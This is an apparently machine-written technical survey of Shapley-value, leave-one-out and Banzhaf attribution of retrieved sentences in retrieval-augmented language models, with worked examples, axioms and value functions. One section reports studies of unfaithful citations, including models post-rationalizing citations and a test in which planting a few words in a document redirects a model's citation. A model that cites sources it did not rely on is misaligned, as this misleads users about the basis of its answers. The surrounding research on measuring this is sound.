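# Shapley-value attribution of sentence contributions in retrieval-augmented language models: methods, validation and limits

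## What it means for a retrieved sentence to contribute to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text relevant to a question and places it in a language model's prompt before the model answers. The fetched text may run to dozens of sentences, while the answer depends on one or two of them, or on none. Attribution methods are meant to identify which sentences the answer depends on. Most remove sentences from the prompt, measure how the answer or its probability changes, and turn the measurements into one score per sentence. The best-known rule for computing these scores is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides what a group achieves together among its members. Before any rule can divide credit, "contribute" must be defined. The word has two senses, and a sentence often contributes in one sense but not the other.

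### From question to answer

A language model stores facts in parameters that do not change after training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives three reasons why this is a poor basis for answering questions: models produce fluent falsehoods, their training data should not include private files such as medical records, and they have no information about events after training ended. RAG supplies the missing text when a question is asked.

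Before a question arrives, indexing software cuts the documents into chunks and stores each one in a searchable form, either as counts of its words or as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The retriever then compares the question with the stored chunks and returns the best matches, often five. The simplest way to cut documents is to put a fixed number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read and write) in each chunk, but this splits content mid-thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The retrieved chunks also may not contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models use retrieved text, treats the retrieved set as a mixture of chunks that hold evidence and chunks that do not.

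The system then assembles the prompt. In *R³AG* (2026), a study of how to choose among retrievers, the prompt contains an instruction to answer from the given documents, then the top five documents with their titles, then the question. In some newer systems, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for, and how often. A sentence retrieved early can then also shape the next search, and deleting it from the final prompt will not reveal that influence.

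The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far; the software picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer R with tokens r₁ to rₙ, written from context C and question Q,

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

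Such products shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + … + log p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

For the 200-token answer, the log-probability is about −21. It would be zero for an answer the model was certain to give, and it falls as the answer becomes less likely.

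Software can compute the probability a model assigns to any text, including an answer the model would no longer give. It feeds in the prompt followed by the answer and reads the probability of each answer token. One can therefore keep the original answer, change the prompt, and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of what year *The Magic Flute* premiered. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model writes "1791" as two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 when the retrieved passages are present, and 0.5 and 0.2 when they are removed. The answer's probability drops from 0.72 to 0.10, and its natural logarithm from −0.33 to −2.30. The difference, 1.97, is the logarithm of 7.2, so the passages made the answer 7.2 times as likely. This measure does not depend on whether the answer is true, since a model can give a false answer a probability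 close to one.

### Sources, ablations and scores

The following example is invented, names included, so its facts should appear in no model's training data.

- Question: Which river flows through the town where Mira Dahl was born?
- Sentence A: Mira Dahl was born in Orvik.
- Sentence B: The Lenna runs through Orvik.
- Sentence C: Orvik lies on the river Lenna.

The answer is the Lenna, and reaching it requires two facts. The prompt contains the first fact once and the second twice. Such repetition is common in RAG because chunks close together in the embedding space are more likely to be retrieved together, as Kim et al. (2026) note in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*.

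Each of the three sentences is a source, meaning a unit of retrieved text that receives a score. An ablation is a run of the model with some sources removed from its prompt. These definitions come from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which writes an ablation as a string of ones and zeros, so 101 keeps A and C and drops B. Three sources allow eight such strings, from the full prompt to the question alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source by deleting its words, but note that a placeholder could replace them instead. An attribution method takes the sources and the answer and gives each source an attribution score, which should reflect how important that source was to the answer. If a user cares about a single claim in a long response, the quantity to measure is the probability of that claim's text, given the prompt and everything the model wrote before it.

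Attribution methods often use sentences as the unit because a sentence usually states something a reader can check, and removing it leaves the surrounding sentences grammatical. Working with sentences also narrows the search for what produced a response. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, two sentences in a 98-sentence context about Antarctica appear to be mainly responsible for the response.

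The mathematics also works for units other than sentences, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) allows anything from a token to a paragraph. Tokens can show which name or number mattered, but measuring the effect of each token's removal directly takes one model run per token (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, 2026). A passage of a thousand tokens needs a thousand runs, while its forty or fifty sentences would need only forty or fifty. Deleting one word can also break a sentence's grammar, so the measured effect includes that damage as well as the lost information. Whole passages and documents need fewer runs because there are fewer of them, but a high score for a document doesn't show which sentence mattered, and it can't divide the credit between A and B if both are in that document.

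Sentences often depend on other sentences for their meaning. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example "He was 25 years old", which no one can interpret without knowing who "he" is. If an ablation deletes the sentence naming George Harrison, the sentence about his age stays in the prompt but loses most of its use. Using smaller units does not solve this problem, because systems that split documents into single factual statements lose the context between the statements, according to *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

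### Causing a statement and supporting it

Separate research communities had been using "attribution" in two senses, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support the statement, whether or not the model used them. Their framework applies contributive attribution only to training data, where a document contributes to the extent that a model trained without it would respond differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the term to text in the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because deleting a sentence requires rerunning the model rather than retraining it.

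A reader can judge whether a source supports a statement without running the model, by checking whether the source contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it or implies it. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether one can properly say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. Several sources may support a statement only jointly, as the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) support a total of 558 minutes. In the Mira Dahl example, A and B together support the answer, and so do A and C. Because the test does not involve the model, the same sources would support the answer if a different model had given it, as Worledge and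 colleagues remark.

A sentence can contribute to an answer without supporting it if the model misreads the sentence. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931, three years after its architect died", and the model answers that the architect died in 1931. Deleting the sentence makes that answer much less likely, so the sentence contributed to it, perhaps more than anything else in the prompt. But the sentence implies that the architect died in 1928, so it does not support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case like this to argue for the contributive sense. A search for support might find nothing and leave the error unexplained, whereas a contributive method would identify the sentence the model misread, which is what one needs to correct the error.

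A retrieved document can support an answer without helping to produce it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer from its parameters alone, even when a retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin. Deleting the document would then leave the answer as likely as before. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trace this to an ambiguity in the contributive sense, which can refer to the contribution of a passage's text or of the knowledge it carries. Removing a passage measures the contribution of its text, so a score near zero may mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already had the same fact from training.

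### Citations that the model writes

Many RAG systems already attach a source to each claim, but ablations are still needed to test whether that source influenced the claim. These systems usually get citations by requesting them in the prompt. The model then generates the citation marks as tokens, like the rest of the answer, and nothing in that process ties a mark to the text that made the preceding words likely. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if it points to a retrieved document that supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

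Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the frontier models, over 94 per cent of the links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. A language model judged support under strict rules, which counted a claim as a failure even if the page merely didn't mention it and applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Outright contradiction is rarer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave seven model configurations identical search results and found that between 1.0 and 9.4 per cent of graded answers had a citation that contradicted them. They also report a case in which the cited source supported a false answer. In August 2026 a deployed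 system said that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal and cited an outdated article on the company's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

It is harder to test whether a document caused an answer, because a citation that happens to fit the answer looks the same as a citation to a document the model used. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models often answer first and then cite whatever document matches, which they call post-rationalization. They took short phrases from a model's cited answer, appended them to other documents, and ran the question again. When the altered document was one the model had judged relevant but not cited, the model cited it in 57 per cent of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control run without the added phrases. In one of their cases,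 the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

Their rates are much lower than 57 per cent: 14.0 per cent of claims on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wallat and colleagues also used, and 2.9 per cent on a set drawn from the wider web. The model and the scoring both differ, so neither figure is a general rate. One variant of the test plants words in a document that the answer already cites elsewhere. The control showed that this variant can produce a high rate even when no words are planted, if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. The inference is also open to doubt because the planted words are in the prompt, and the model may have drawn on them in the second run. Wallat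 and colleagues concede that their test assumes the insertion leaves the model's internal process unchanged. Still, the experiments establish that a few matching words can redirect a citation while a passage that supports the claim remains available to the model, so a citation alone can't be treated as a record of what caused the claim.

### Four decisions in every method

Measuring contribution requires intervening on the prompt, and every method that does so has the same four steps. The first is to choose the units, here the sentences A, B and C. The second is to define a value function, v(S), that scores any subset S of them. A common choice is the log-probability of the original answer when only the sentences in S remain. The third is to choose which subsets to run, since n units have 2ⁿ subsets and the 98 sentences about Antarctica have more than 10²⁹. The fourth is to turn the results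 into credit. The simplest rule, leave-one-out, gives each sentence the drop in v when that sentence alone is removed. The Shapley value averages a sentence's effect on v over every order in which the sentences could be added to the prompt. *ContextCite* fits a simple linear model to a sample of ablations and uses its weights as the scores. Two methods can share the first three steps and still score A, B and C differently, because B and C can each stand in for the other and credit rules treat that redundancy differently.

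## How the Shapley value divides credit among sentences

Different credit rules give different results even for the three sentences on Mira Dahl. To compare them, suppose that v(S) is 1 if the sentences in S are enough for the model to answer "the Lenna", and 0 otherwise. Sentence A gives her birthplace, and B and C each name the river there, so the model needs A and at least one of B and C. The value is therefore 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five subsets, including the empty set. With a real value function, such as the answer's log-probability, nearly every subset would have a different value, but the calculations would be the same.

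### The average over orders

Imagine adding the sentences to an empty prompt one at a time. A sentence's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins, and this depends on what is already there. B contributes 1 if it joins A alone, and 0 in every other case. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging the contribution over every possible order. For a source i,

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))], summed over all orders π.

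Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of source i, n is the number of sources, and n! (that is, n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is the number of orders in which they can join. The symbol π stands for one of those orders, and Pᵢ(π) for the set of sources that come before i in it. The bracket is therefore i's marginal contribution in that order. Three sentences have six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
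|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In each order, the sentence that completes the answer receives all the credit. A completes it in the four of six orders where B or C comes before A. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B.

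These orders are used only in the calculation, and the software never rearranges the sentences in the prompt. To measure v({A, C}), it deletes B and leaves A and C in their original order.

### The same value as a sum over subsets

Different orders often repeat the same comparison. In both B, C, A and C, B, A, for instance, A joins the pair {B, C}. Collecting the repeats gives a second form of the formula:

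φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S that leave out i.

|S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S, and no other sources, come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the sources before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With three sources, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single source and 1/3 for the pair. A's score is then 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1, which is 2/3 again.

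Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, use both forms to work out what a search company might owe the writers whose documents it summarises. They write the weight as 1/n divided by the number of subsets of the same size as S, which shows that each subset size receives the same total weight, 1/n.

### Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value

The leave-one-out score of a source is v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the set of all sources. A scores 1 − 0 = 1. B and C each score 1 − 1 = 0, because when one is removed, the other still names the river. The Banzhaf value averages a source's marginal contribution over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the other sources, weighting each equally. A adds 1 to three of its four subsets and scores 3/4. B adds 1 only to {A} and scores 1/4, as does C.

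All three rules are weighted averages of the same marginal contributions, as Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, set out for the case of valuing training examples. Only the weights differ:

| Already in the prompt | A adds | B adds, with A and B swapped in the first column | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
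| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Leave-one-out removes each sentence only from the full prompt, so B and C both score 0 because either can replace the other. Ye and Yoganarasimhan object that someone who trusted these zeros and discarded both sentences would lose the answer. The scores (1, 0, 0) add up to 1 here only by chance. In an example from Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), *llmSHAP*, two sources are both necessary, so each scores 1 and the total is 2, although the whole prompt is worth 1. If a prompt contains two copies of a sentence that is sufficient alone, both score 0.

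The Banzhaf scores add up to 1.25. B and C score higher than under Shapley's rule because they contribute only when added to single-sentence subsets, which carry half the total weight under the Banzhaf rule and a third under Shapley's. A also scores higher, because it adds nothing to the empty prompt, which has less weight under the Banzhaf rule. The two rules differ more as the number of retrieved sentences grows. A sentence retrieved with 20 others can join a subset of any size from 0 to 20, and the Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/21. Under the Banzhaf value, subsets of 8 to 12 sentences have 74 per cent of the weight because there are so many of them, and the empty prompt has about one part in a million. A Banzhaf score therefore mostly measures what a sentence adds when about half of the others are already in the prompt.

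Wang and Jia favor the Banzhaf value because its rankings are less sensitive to noise in v. Their sources are training examples, and v is the accuracy of a network trained on a subset of them, which varies from run to run. They define a rule's safety margin as the smallest disturbance to v that can reverse the ranking of two sources that the undisturbed v clearly separates. By their formulas, with ten sources, the Shapley value's margin is 5.8 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times that of leave-one-out. Errors in a few subsets do the most harm when a rule gives those subsets heavy weight, and the Banzhaf value limits this harm by weighting all subsets equally. In a test on 20 images, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with the Banzhaf value, 0.04 with the Shapley value and 0.001 with leave-one-out. The advantage should matter less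 when v is the log-probability of a fixed answer, since the same prompt gives nearly the same number each time.

It is less clear how much the choice of rule changes practical results. *Compositional RL* (2026) scored language models working in groups of four, rather than sentences, and computed all three scores for each group from the same 16 subset values. Leave-one-out broadly tracked the size of the other two scores, but its rank correlations with them were only 0.31 and 0.42. Its scores were also lower in nearly every case, as expected when the remaining models can make up for a missing one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which tested a method for discarding retrieved text, found leave-one-out reasonable when computation was limited and the Shapley value better when accuracy mattered more.

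### The four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four conditions. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) lists these as efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the dummy (or null) player. Shapley's own paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), began from three conditions. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, *Shapley value*, gives a version in which the first of the three combines efficiency with the null-player condition.

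Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all sources) − v(no sources). The Shapley value satisfies this because the contributions in each order already add up to that difference. Each contribution is the change in v when one source is added, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Game theorists usually set v(no sources) to 0, but a language model gives the answer some probability from the question alone, so Naudot and colleagues measure from that baseline. Subtracting the baseline from the value of every subset does not change the marginal contributions, so the scores stay the same.

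In the earlier example of *The Magic Flute*, the log-probability of "1791" was −0.33 with the retrieved passages and −2.30 without them. The Shapley values of the sentences must add up to the difference, 1.97, regardless of how many sentences there are. They do not explain the −2.30 itself. If the model already gives an answer a high probability without retrieval, the values add up to almost zero. A misleading sentence can lower v and may therefore have a negative value, in which case the positive values add up to more than the total.

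The symmetry axiom requires two sentences to have equal scores if adding either one makes the same difference to every subset that contains neither. B and C meet this condition here. In a real prompt, two sentences that state the same fact may not quite meet it, because their wording or position affects the answer's probability. Their scores can then differ without violating the axiom.

A null player is a sentence that never changes v, whatever else is in the prompt, and it must score 0. If the retriever had also returned a sentence about Orvik's town hall, and adding it to a subset never changed v, that sentence would be null. B is not null, even though its leave-one-out score is 0, because it completes the answer when A is present and C is missing.

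Additivity requires that if two value functions on the same sources are added together, subset by subset, each source's score under the sum equals the sum of its scores under the two functions. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a sentence's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the tokens. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes these token-level scores for each retrieved document. In the *Magic Flute* example, with all the passages treated as one source, the first token of "1791" accounts for 0.47 of the 1.97 and the second for 1.50. Ye and Yoganarasimhan use the same property to add up a document's value over many queries, or over several measures of a summary's quality.

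### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof that only one rule satisfies these axioms starts with a simple kind of game, in which v is 1 if every member of some group R is present and 0 otherwise. Sources outside R are null, so they score 0. Sources inside R are symmetric, and by efficiency their scores add up to 1, so each must receive 1/|R|.

Every value function with v(no sources) = 0 is a sum of such games, each multiplied by some positive or negative number. For Mira Dahl, v equals the game for {A, B}, plus the game for {A, C}, minus the game for {A, B, C}. The subtraction is necessary because the full prompt would otherwise count twice. Additivity then fixes the scores:

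- A: 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3
- B: 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6
- C: 0 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition but fail efficiency. Dividing the Banzhaf scores by their total gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which differs from the Shapley values. The rescaled rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition, so by the uniqueness theorem it must violate additivity.

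The theorem's force depends on whether its axioms are acceptable, and Serrano regards additivity as the one with the least ethical content, a mathematical convenience. The Shapley value can be uniquely characterized without it. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other axioms with one condition. If a player's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one game as in another, its score must be too. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all three. Young's condition is easy to accept for sentences, since it means that a sentence can't lose credit by becoming more useful in every context.

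Efficiency is more open to dispute. Wang and Jia report the view that it is not essential in machine learning, where many applications use only the ranking of the scores and the total has no monetary meaning. For example, someone looking for the sentence behind an error needs only a ranking. The total matters to Ye and Yoganarasimhan, who want to divide revenue. They found that paying eight retrieved reviews equally gave amounts that differed from the Shapley values by more than 150 per cent on average, and that paying by relevance to the query gave a difference of more than 30 per cent. These differences are evidence of unfairness only for someone who accepts the axioms as a definition of fairness. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the Shapley value one view of fairness among several.

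### Additivity does not mean that sentences act separately

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) write in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the axioms generally fail in RAG because "the log-likelihood utility is non-additive" and documents interact. They correctly state the additivity axiom at one point as a claim about combined games, but elsewhere they describe it as the requirement that v(S) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) whenever S is split into two separate parts, S₁ and S₂. That requirement is a property of some value functions, whereas the axiom is a condition on the rule that turns a value function into scores.

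The Mira Dahl example lacks the property that Nematov and colleagues describe: v({A, B}) is 1, while v({A}) + v({B}) is 0. Yet the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms on it. The scores add up to 1, B and C score the same, and an irrelevant fourth sentence would score 0. To check additivity, add the game for {A, B, C} to v. Subset by subset, the result equals the game for {A, B} plus the game for {A, C}. The scores agree whichever way one computes them:

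(2/3, 1/6, 1/6) + (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (1, 1/2, 1/2) = (1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2).

Shapley's rule is useful because v need not be additive across sentences, and the rule covers cases where sentences interact. If v had to be additive, each sentence would add its own fixed amount to every subset it joined. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores would all equal that amount, so there would be little need for a credit rule. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rely on this generality in *Explaining the "Why"*, where they apply the rule to business statistics. One difficult case they name is a count of distinct items, such as users, where the total for two groups is not the sum of their counts if some users belong to both.

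The theorem needs only a fixed number for every subset. The log-probability that a deterministic model assigns to a given answer meets this requirement, and Naudot and colleagues conclude that the axioms "apply verbatim" under such conditions. The axioms can fail when software generates a new random answer each time it evaluates a subset, but that failure comes from the randomness rather than from interaction between documents.

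Linear surrogate models predict v by adding up one weight per source, so their predictions are additive across sources by construction. Nematov and colleagues show the same confusion when they say this construction upholds the additivity axiom, which is a different property. This doesn't affect their measurements, because they computed the Shapley values with the correct formula.

Their worry about interactions is reasonable, because one number per sentence can't record which sentences depend on each other. The Shapley values of B and C add up to 1/3, but v({B, C}) is 0, and those of A and B add up to 5/6, while v({A, B}) is 1. The axioms guarantee a consistent division of the total, but not that adding scores will predict the effect of removing several sentences at once.

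### The cost of exact computation

An exact Shapley value requires v for every subset of the sentences, and each value takes one run of the model. Three sentences need 8 runs, ten need 1,024, and 20 need 1,048,576. The formula over orders needs no more runs than this, because the 3,628,800 orders of ten sentences pass through the same 1,024 subsets, and the software can run each subset once and store the result. Naudot and colleagues calculate that without storage the number of runs for n sources grows as n × 2ⁿ, which is 10,240 for ten sources. Exact Banzhaf values generally need the same 2ⁿ subset values, while leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs, or 21 for 20 sentences.

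At ten runs a second, computing exact values for one answer would take 29 hours with 20 sentences and more than three years with 30. Researchers who compute exact values therefore keep the number of sources small. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used eight reviews per query, and Nematov and colleagues used ten documents. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) divided its prompts into four fields and computed exact Banzhaf values for the log-probability of numerical answers.

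## How to score the answer when some sentences are removed

A credit rule can only divide what v measures, so a sentence's Shapley value depends on the choice of v. In the Mira Dahl example, v was 1 when the sentences were enough for the answer "the Lenna" and 0 otherwise. A real model gives that answer some probability whatever the prompt contains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability is 0.001 with no sentences or with A alone, 0.2 with B or C or both, and 0.8 with A and at least one of the other two. The 0.2 is plausible because a prompt that contains only B names a single river, and a model that guesses will probably guess that one. These probabilities give the following shares of the total Shapley value:

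| Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: 1 if p is above one half, otherwise 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Probability, p | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Logit, log(p / (1 − p)) | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Log-probability, log p | 14% | 43% | 43% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but A has the largest share in the first two rows and the smallest in the last two. Logarithms compare probabilities by their ratio. The rise from 0.001 to 0.2 is a factor of 200 and needs only B or C. A contributes only to the rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which is a factor of four. Log-probability is therefore better for finding where the river's name came from, and probability for finding what turned a guess into a firm answer.

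### The log-probability of the original answer

The *Magic Flute* example used the log-probability of the original answer, R. For a subset S, this value function is

v(S) = log p(R | S, Q).

Nematov and colleagues compute the score by teacher forcing, in which the model receives the tokens of the original answer instead of writing its own. Suppose the original answer was "Her town lies on the Lenna", and without B and C the model would have written "The documents do not name the river". The software still feeds the model "Her town lies on the" and reads the probability of "Lenna". Because every token is known in advance, one pass through the model scores the whole answer, without random sampling.

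Teacher forcing requires the model's probabilities for text that the user supplies. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that these are easy to obtain from a model that runs locally rather than behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The resulting v applies only to one exact wording. If a deletion makes the model switch from "the Lenna" to "the River Lenna", v falls although the meaning is the same. A low v also does not show whether the model would have refused, named another river or rephrased the answer.

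Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, apply the same calculation to a different text. Their model fills gaps in computer code with the help of snippets retrieved from other files, and they score the correct missing code, Y, instead of the model's own output:

v(S) = (1/|Y|) × [log p(Y | X, S) − log p(Y | X)].

X is the code around the gap and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. Subtracting the second term makes v zero when S is empty. This v measures how much the snippets help the model predict the right code, which suits the authors' aim of training a model to discard unhelpful snippets. It is poor for tracing errors, because in the earlier example of the bridge and its architect, only a v based on the model's wrong answer, 1931, can connect that answer to the sentence the model misread.

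A higher log-probability also does not guarantee better output, since the model may still assign a higher probability to some other text. Huo and colleagues therefore generate completions from a short list of promising sets of snippets and keep the set whose completion is closest to the correct code.

### The logit-scaled probability

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same probability, which needs the same access, but transform it differently:

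v(S) = log [p / (1 − p)], where p = p(R | S, Q).

They use the logit because they fit a linear model to v, and a linear model can predict any number. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and its logarithm can't exceed 0, but the logit can take any value.

The log-probability and logit scales differ noticeably only when the answer is fairly likely. If a sentence raises p from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-probability rises by 2.30 and the logit by 2.31. If it raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-probability rises by 0.10 and the logit by 2.40. For *The Magic Flute*, where the passages raised p from 0.10 to 0.72, the increases are 1.97 and 3.14. A long answer nearly always has a tiny total probability, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the two scales give almost the same score. The choice matters for short answers such as names and dates, where a sentence that raises an already high probability scores much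 higher on the logit scale.

### Answer length and wording

Huo and colleagues divide the score v by the number of tokens in the answer, while Nematov and colleagues do not. Dividing does not change the ranking within one answer, because it divides every Shapley value by the same number, but it does change comparisons between answers. For example, the passages about *The Magic Flute* contribute 1.97 to a two-token answer, or 0.99 per token. For a 200-token answer, the same total would be 0.01 per token.

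Averaging does not remove a second effect of length, which arises within a single long answer. A retrieved sentence that makes each of 200 tokens slightly more likely, perhaps because the model has picked up its style, can score as high as the sentence that determined the date. This happens because the score combines the changes across all tokens, so many small changes can give the same total as one large change.

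A document's wording can affect its score because models often copy from their sources. Nematov and colleagues gave a model two near-duplicate documents about the traditional greeting in an invented place called Blimpton. One described "touching elbows" and the other an "elbow-touch greeting". Whichever document came first received the higher score, which they attribute to a bias towards early positions. But the answer also changed with the order, repeating the phrasing of the first document each time. A document that contains the exact words of the answer makes those words more likely than a paraphrase does, so copying could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the answer fixed and swapping only the documents.

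### One statement in a long answer

Someone who doubts one claim in a long answer can restrict the sum to that claim's tokens. For a statement that runs from token rᵢ to token rⱼ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the probability of the whole answer with

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | S, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

To score only the second statement in the answer "*The Magic Flute* is an opera by Mozart. It premiered in 1791", the software feeds the model the first statement unchanged and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the second. This requires no extra runs, because scoring the whole answer already produced a probability for every token. With log-probabilities, a source's Shapley values for the separate statements add up to its value for the whole answer. They don't with logits, because the logit of a product is not the sum of the logits.

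The earlier part of an answer can hide a source's contribution to a later statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", written from a source that mentions the birth year. When the software removes the source and scores the second statement, the first statement stays in the input. The model can still infer the age from "1990", so the source scores close to zero even though the claim depends on it. Scoring the two statements together would capture the source's contribution but would not give each claim its own score. The same problem occurs when a long answer repeats a fact, because the model can copy the later mention from the earlier one.

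### Comparing whole distributions

A log-probability uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, of which one of their models has about 152,000. At each position in the answer, let P be the model's distribution over the next token with the full prompt, P′ the distribution after a deletion, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is

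JSD(P, P′) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ P′(x) log₂ [P′(x)/M(x)], summed over all tokens x.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two next-token distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. Li and colleagues delete one sentence at a time, feed the original answer to the model by teacher forcing, and add up the divergences over all positions. The sentence with the largest sum ranks first. This is a leave-one-out score, not a Shapley value. The same measure would give a Shapley value if v(S) were set to minus the summed divergence between the model's distributions under the full prompt and under a prompt with only the sentences in S. The scores would then add up to the divergence between the full prompt and a prompt with no sentences.

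In the *Magic Flute* example, the second token of "1791" had a probability of 0.9 with the passages and 0.2 without them. If a single alternative token has the remaining probability in each case, the JSD is 0.40 bits. It would also be 0.40 bits if the passages had lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.2. JSD doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell, so a leave-one-out ranking based on it can't distinguish a sentence that made the answer more likely from one that made it less likely. The change in log-probability would have opposite signs in the two cases.

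JSD also increases when probability shifts among other tokens, even if the answer stays as likely as before. Suppose the written token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the other 0.5 moves from one alternative to another. The written token's log-probability doesn't change, but the JSD is 0.5 bits, which is higher than when the date became much less likely.

Li and colleagues tested JSD against four other measures on questions that require several facts, and found that JSD gave the best accuracy for the computation spent. They suggest this is because each of the other measures has a drawback. Kullback-Leibler divergence, from which JSD is built, grows without limit when a deletion makes a token almost impossible. Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy need a distance between tokens, and no standard one exists. They consider total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes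 in probability, too coarse because moving 5 per cent of the probability between unlikely tokens counts as much as taking 5 per cent from the top token.

The last objection applies to JSD too. If an unlikely token's entire 5 per cent probability moves to a token that had none, the JSD is 0.050 bits. If the same 5 per cent comes instead from the top token, which falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the JSD is only 0.026 bits. JSD's better results must therefore have some other cause.

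Because the scores are sums over individual tokens, they can show where in an answer a source had its effect. The largest divergence was at "two" in the answer "A mosquito has two wings", and at pieces of the founders' names in an answer about who founded a Scottish shipyard.

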